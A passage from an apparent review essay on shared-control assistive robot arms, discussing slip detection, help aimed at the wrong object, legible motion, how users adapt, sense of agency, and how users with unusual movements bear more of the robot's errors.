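| 20% | 180 | 40 | 18% |

Overruling every flagged command is worthwhile for the user who slips 1 per cent of the time only if obeying a slip does at least 5.5 times as much harm as overruling a deliberate command. For the user who slips 20 per cent of the time, a quarter as much harm is enough.

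Designers who want to improve the detector should usually start by reducing its false alarms. If it caught every slip of the user who slips 5 per cent of the time, 49 per cent of its interventions would still be wrong. If it instead wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of deliberate commands, that share would fall to 17 per cent. This problem could not appear in Gopinath and colleagues' breath-switch study, because their robot already had the correct command at every step.

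### Help towards the wrong object

In *Towards Shared Control in Clutter*, Welser, Quere and colleagues (2026) measured how long a robot spent helping users towards the wrong object. Their wheelchair-mounted arm begins to help when the gripper enters a region around an object. These regions overlap when objects stand close together, so a user steering past one object to reach another may trigger help with the wrong one.

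Three able-bodied people who knew the system used it to pick up a mug from behind two other objects, put it down in front, and open a drawer. Each did this three times. With the existing method, the robot gave the wrong help 56 per cent of the time, and eight of the nine attempts to move the mug failed. Welser and colleagues then shrank the regions until they barely overlapped. After that, the robot gave the wrong help 3 per cent of the time, and every attempt succeeded.

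The participants were real users with known goals, and the failures did not depend on slips. The users meant to steer past the other objects, and the robot mistook this step in their plan for their goal. A system that can make this mistake with steady, experienced users will probably make it more often with someone who accidentally pushes the arm into the wrong region.

Wrong help is worse when it is hard to undo. In *The Impacts of Unreliable Autonomy in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Lin, Krishnan and Li (2023) had 13 people sort coloured objects with a remote robot arm. The researchers made the robot choose the wrong object or location on some trials, and miss a grasp or put an object down slightly out of place on others. The wrong choices generally made the arm travel further and required more physical effort from the operator. Twelve of the 13 participants were more willing to use the robot's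 help if its errors were the small, easily corrected ones.

Correcting the robot can also become harder the longer it has been confident. *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems* (Aronson and Short, 2024) shows that in a standard shared-autonomy method, the effort needed to change goals is proportional to the effort the user has already spent on the old one. Suppose each push towards an object multiplies the odds that the user wants it by four, and the user pushes ten times towards the cup before deciding that they want the bottle. They must then push ten times towards the bottle just to make the robot consider both equally likely.

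Jain and Argall's 10 per cent allowance for changes of mind prevents this build-up, because the robot's belief in the cup levels off at about 96 per cent. Two pushes towards the bottle are then enough to make it the more likely goal, however many pushes came before.

### Making the robot's guess visible

When two objects lie in nearly the same direction, the shortest path to one looks much like the shortest path to the other, so the user cannot tell which the robot has inferred. *Legible Shared Autonomy* describes a robot that chooses each movement by maximising

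λ × [log P(movement | inferred goal) − log P(movement | most likely rival goal)] − remaining distance to the inferred goal

The probabilities come from a Boltzmann model of how a person would move towards each goal. If a movement suits both goals equally well, the term in square brackets is zero. The setting λ determines how far the robot will depart from the shortest path to make its guess obvious.

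Twenty people tested the method by steering a dot towards one of two neighbouring targets on a screen. The program paused halfway and asked whether the robot had understood them. They were also asked which target the robot had inferred. With standard help, they said the robot had understood them in 38 per cent of trials and identified the inferred target correctly in 54 per cent, barely better than guessing. With a medium setting of λ, which made the movements clearer, both figures were 96 per cent, and with a high setting both were 99 per cent.

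Another 15 people used a real robot arm to reach for the box the experimenters had assigned, one of two placed 8 centimetres apart. Clearer movements reduced the average size of their joystick inputs by 27 per cent but made the task take 12 per cent longer (11.1 seconds instead of 9.9). Some participants in the screen test found the highest setting too assertive.

These results mainly show that people relax when they can see that the robot has understood them. The experiments did not directly test what happens when the robot is confident and wrong. *Legible Shared Autonomy* acknowledges that clear, forceful movements could make a wrong guess harder to resist. In its settings, the user's share of control fell from 60 per cent to 20 per cent as the robot became certain of the goal and drew close to it. Until the robot's belief changed, a user who then pushed directly away from the wrong box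 at full speed would only slow the arm to 60 per cent of its speed.

Letting go of the stick would not stop the arm either, because this robot then takes full control. That is convenient when the robot is right, but a person who lets go in alarm would also give it full control.

### Users adapt to the help

Robots usually infer a person's goal by assuming that people steer as they would without help. Aronson and Short (2024), in *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*, found that people change how they steer once the robot starts to help. They asked 24 people, mostly students, to pop moving bubbles on a screen with a fast, hard-to-control ball. In one version, the players had full control. In another, the computer averaged their commands with its own. In a third, the computer moved the ball itself and used their key presses only to infer which bubble they wanted.

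When players shared control with the computer, many stopped aiming precisely and steered towards groups of bubbles, leaving the computer to do the rest. When the computer used their key presses only to infer their goal, ten described pressing keys more or less at random and eight described doing very little. Players' scores were highest in that version because any bubble would do. If they had wanted a particular bubble, the computer would have had to infer which one from key presses that no longer revealed a goal.

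In a second experiment, 30 passers-by steered a robot arm to pick up one of two cups of sweets, while the assistance pulled the arm towards empty points on the table. The operators' errors were real, and the cups were their known targets. They succeeded in 35 per cent of their first four attempts. Those who had struggled then tried a slower arm with weaker assistance and succeeded in 61 of 64 attempts. People improved with practice, and some described looking for positions where the arm would stay still.

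People who compensate for the robot's pull can mislead it. Suppose a user wants the arm to go straight ahead, but the robot, which has an equal share of control, pulls it 30 degrees to the right. The user has to push 30 degrees to the left to keep the arm straight. That push is deliberate and accurate, but it does not point at the goal. A robot that ignores its own pull will take the push as evidence that the goal is on the left.

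The robot records its own commands, so it could allow for them when it interprets the user's commands. But it would also need to estimate whether the user has noticed the pull and how well they have learned to counter it. Some of the passers-by first moved the stick just to see how the arm responded, which would mislead a robot that treats every movement as a step towards a goal.

### Correct help can also have a cost

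People may dislike losing control even when the robot has the right goal. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) studied the feeling that one's own actions cause what happens. In their study, 24 people steered an arm towards a small can, with the robot's share of control set to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent. The robot always had the correct target. As its share rose, the arm took shorter paths, but people felt less in control.

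Participants then did further tasks with a dial that let them choose the robot's share. In about half of the 192 trials, the average setting was close to 50 per cent, and in a fifth it was close to 100. The dial started at 50 per cent each time, and in two-thirds of trials participants didn't move it during the task, so these figures may reflect the default as much as people's preferences. Collier and colleagues also cite studies in which other kinds of automation increased people's sense of control.

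They suggest that a robot could monitor this feeling by measuring the angle between the user's command and the arm's movement. But this measure would not distinguish a slip from a deliberate command. If a user's hand jerks to the right and the robot keeps the arm on course, the angle is large, although the arm has done what the user meant. In the Lunar Lander study by Reddy and colleagues, when the machine changed players' commands, they agreed more strongly that their intended actions had been carried out. A better measure would compare the arm's movement with the intended command, which the robot would again have to estimate.

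### Who bears the errors?

A detector that works well for most people may work badly for someone whose deliberate movements are unusual or vary from day to day. Consider two users of the same robot, with invented but plausible figures:

| | Typical user | User with unusual movements |
|---|---|---|
| Share of commands that are slips | 5% | 20% |
| Share of slips caught | 90% | 70% |
| Share of deliberate commands wrongly flagged | 5% | 20% |
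| Deliberate commands overruled per 1,000 commands | 47.5 | 160 |
| Slips missed per 1,000 commands | 5 | 60 |
| Share of interventions that are wrong | 51% | 53% |

The robot overrules the second user's deliberate commands more than three times as often as the first user's, and it misses 12 times as many of the second user's slips. A designer who checked only the share of wrong interventions would not see this difference, because that share is nearly the same for both users. An average over many users would also hide it. If 19 users in 20 were typical and the rest were like the second user, the robot would overrule an average of 53 deliberate commands per 1,000, close to the typical user's figure.

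The second user may also find each error harder to correct, because they have to use the same difficult controls to do it. Designers should therefore report how often the robot overrules deliberate commands for each user, and measure it again when that user is tired or unwell.

Most of the evidence on wrong help comes from people unlike the intended users. Lin and colleagues' participants were 26 years old on average, and most were experienced video game players. Collier and colleagues warn that their findings do not apply directly to disabled people, who may experience control differently.

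The studies that do include disabled users measured performance and preference, but not how often the robot mistook a slip for a goal or the reverse. None of these studies documents an accident in someone's home that resulted from such a mistake, but that is not evidence of safety. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* notes that researchers have tested much of this technology in laboratories or similar settings, where failures have minor consequences, and that few systems have had repeated use at home.

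### A wrong choice, carried out well

None of the safeguards so far helps a user who has forgotten taking this morning's tablet and reaches for another. A slip detector won't flag a steady push towards the bottle. Clearer movements don't help either, because they only show that the robot is heading for the bottle, as the user expects. Good assistance may even make things worse, because a user whose robot finishes in ten seconds has less time to remember the first tablet than one who has to steer carefully for 30.

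Operators may also pay less attention when a robot assists them. In Lin and colleagues' experiment with reliable automation, people looked at the relevant objects and camera views for 71 per cent of the task when they steered by hand, but only 48 per cent when the robot did most of the work. The study did not test whether they were less likely to notice their own mistakes.

A robot should give a warning if

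P(mistake) × P(warning changes the choice) × harm avoided > cost of the warning

Suppose a second dose is 1,000 times as bad as an interruption, and half of people who have made a mistake heed the warning. The robot should then warn whenever the chance of a mistake is above 0.2 per cent. But if it warns with every tablet, the user may learn to dismiss the warnings. If only one warning in 20 still works, the robot should interrupt only when the chance of a mistake is above 2 per cent. A warning that appears only when the tablet count is lower than expected would be more useful than one that appears every time.

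Robots can sometimes change people's plans without losing their trust. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues (2017) designed a robot that guides people towards a more effective strategy, sometimes against their own preference, using a model of how readily each person adapts. In their experiment, people and robots performed better together when the robot did this than when it strictly followed the person's preference, and people continued to trust the robot.

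This depends on the robot having the better strategy. If a carer has moved tablets to another bottle and the robot's record of doses is wrong, guiding the user away could make them miss a dose they need.

It is unclear how often robots help people carry out a mistaken choice. Welser et al., Lin et al., and Collier et al. all told people what to fetch or sort, so their experiments were not designed to detect someone choosing the wrong goal.

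### How much should the robot do?

An occasional wrong guess by the robot may be acceptable to some people because they couldn't do the task at all without strong assistance. Hagengruber, Quere and colleagues (2025), in *An assistive robot that enables people with amyotrophia to perform sequences of everyday activities*, tested a wheelchair-mounted arm with three people whose muscles had wasted. The participants controlled it through electrical signals from their bodies, while the robot coordinated the arm and wheelchair. All three could carry out everyday tasks, including pouring a drink, opening a drawer, and opening a door and driving through it.

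People without impairments also accept a lot of help when it works. In Lin and colleagues' sorting task, participants took 116 seconds by hand, 83 seconds when the robot did the precise movements, and 44 seconds when it did nearly everything under their supervision. Twelve of the 13 liked supervising best. That number was still twelve when the robot made occasional errors, but fell to five when errors were frequent.

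Other users would rather keep control, even when it takes more effort. Collier and colleagues describe a three-week study in which people with spinal cord injuries used an assistive arm either manually or with full automation. Automation took much less effort, but average satisfaction at the end was higher with manual control. They also cite a study of robot-assisted feeding in which people with mobility impairments tended to prefer methods that took more effort but gave them more control.

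Styler, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a Vision-Guided Shared-Control Robotic Arm System with Power Wheelchair Users*, found that people with similar needs can disagree about whether they want help. Twelve wheelchair users made popcorn and simulated getting a drink, using a robot arm with and without help. Help reduced their workload, saved time and raised their success rate, even though they always tried it before manual control, so practice should have favoured the manual trials. Yet only six preferred the help, five preferred manual control and one had no preference.

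Their system also shows that a robot can help a lot without guessing the goal. The user steers the arm roughly into place, and a circle appears over the object on a touchscreen. The robot waits for the user to tap the circle, then performs the movement that is hard to do with a joystick. The user therefore chooses both the object and when to start.

Users can still tap by accident, and some people cannot use a touchscreen. A designer could have the robot at the kitchen table wait a second after a tap, show clearly which object it is about to fetch, and stop whenever the user gives any further command. An accidental tap on the bottle would then waste only a few seconds.
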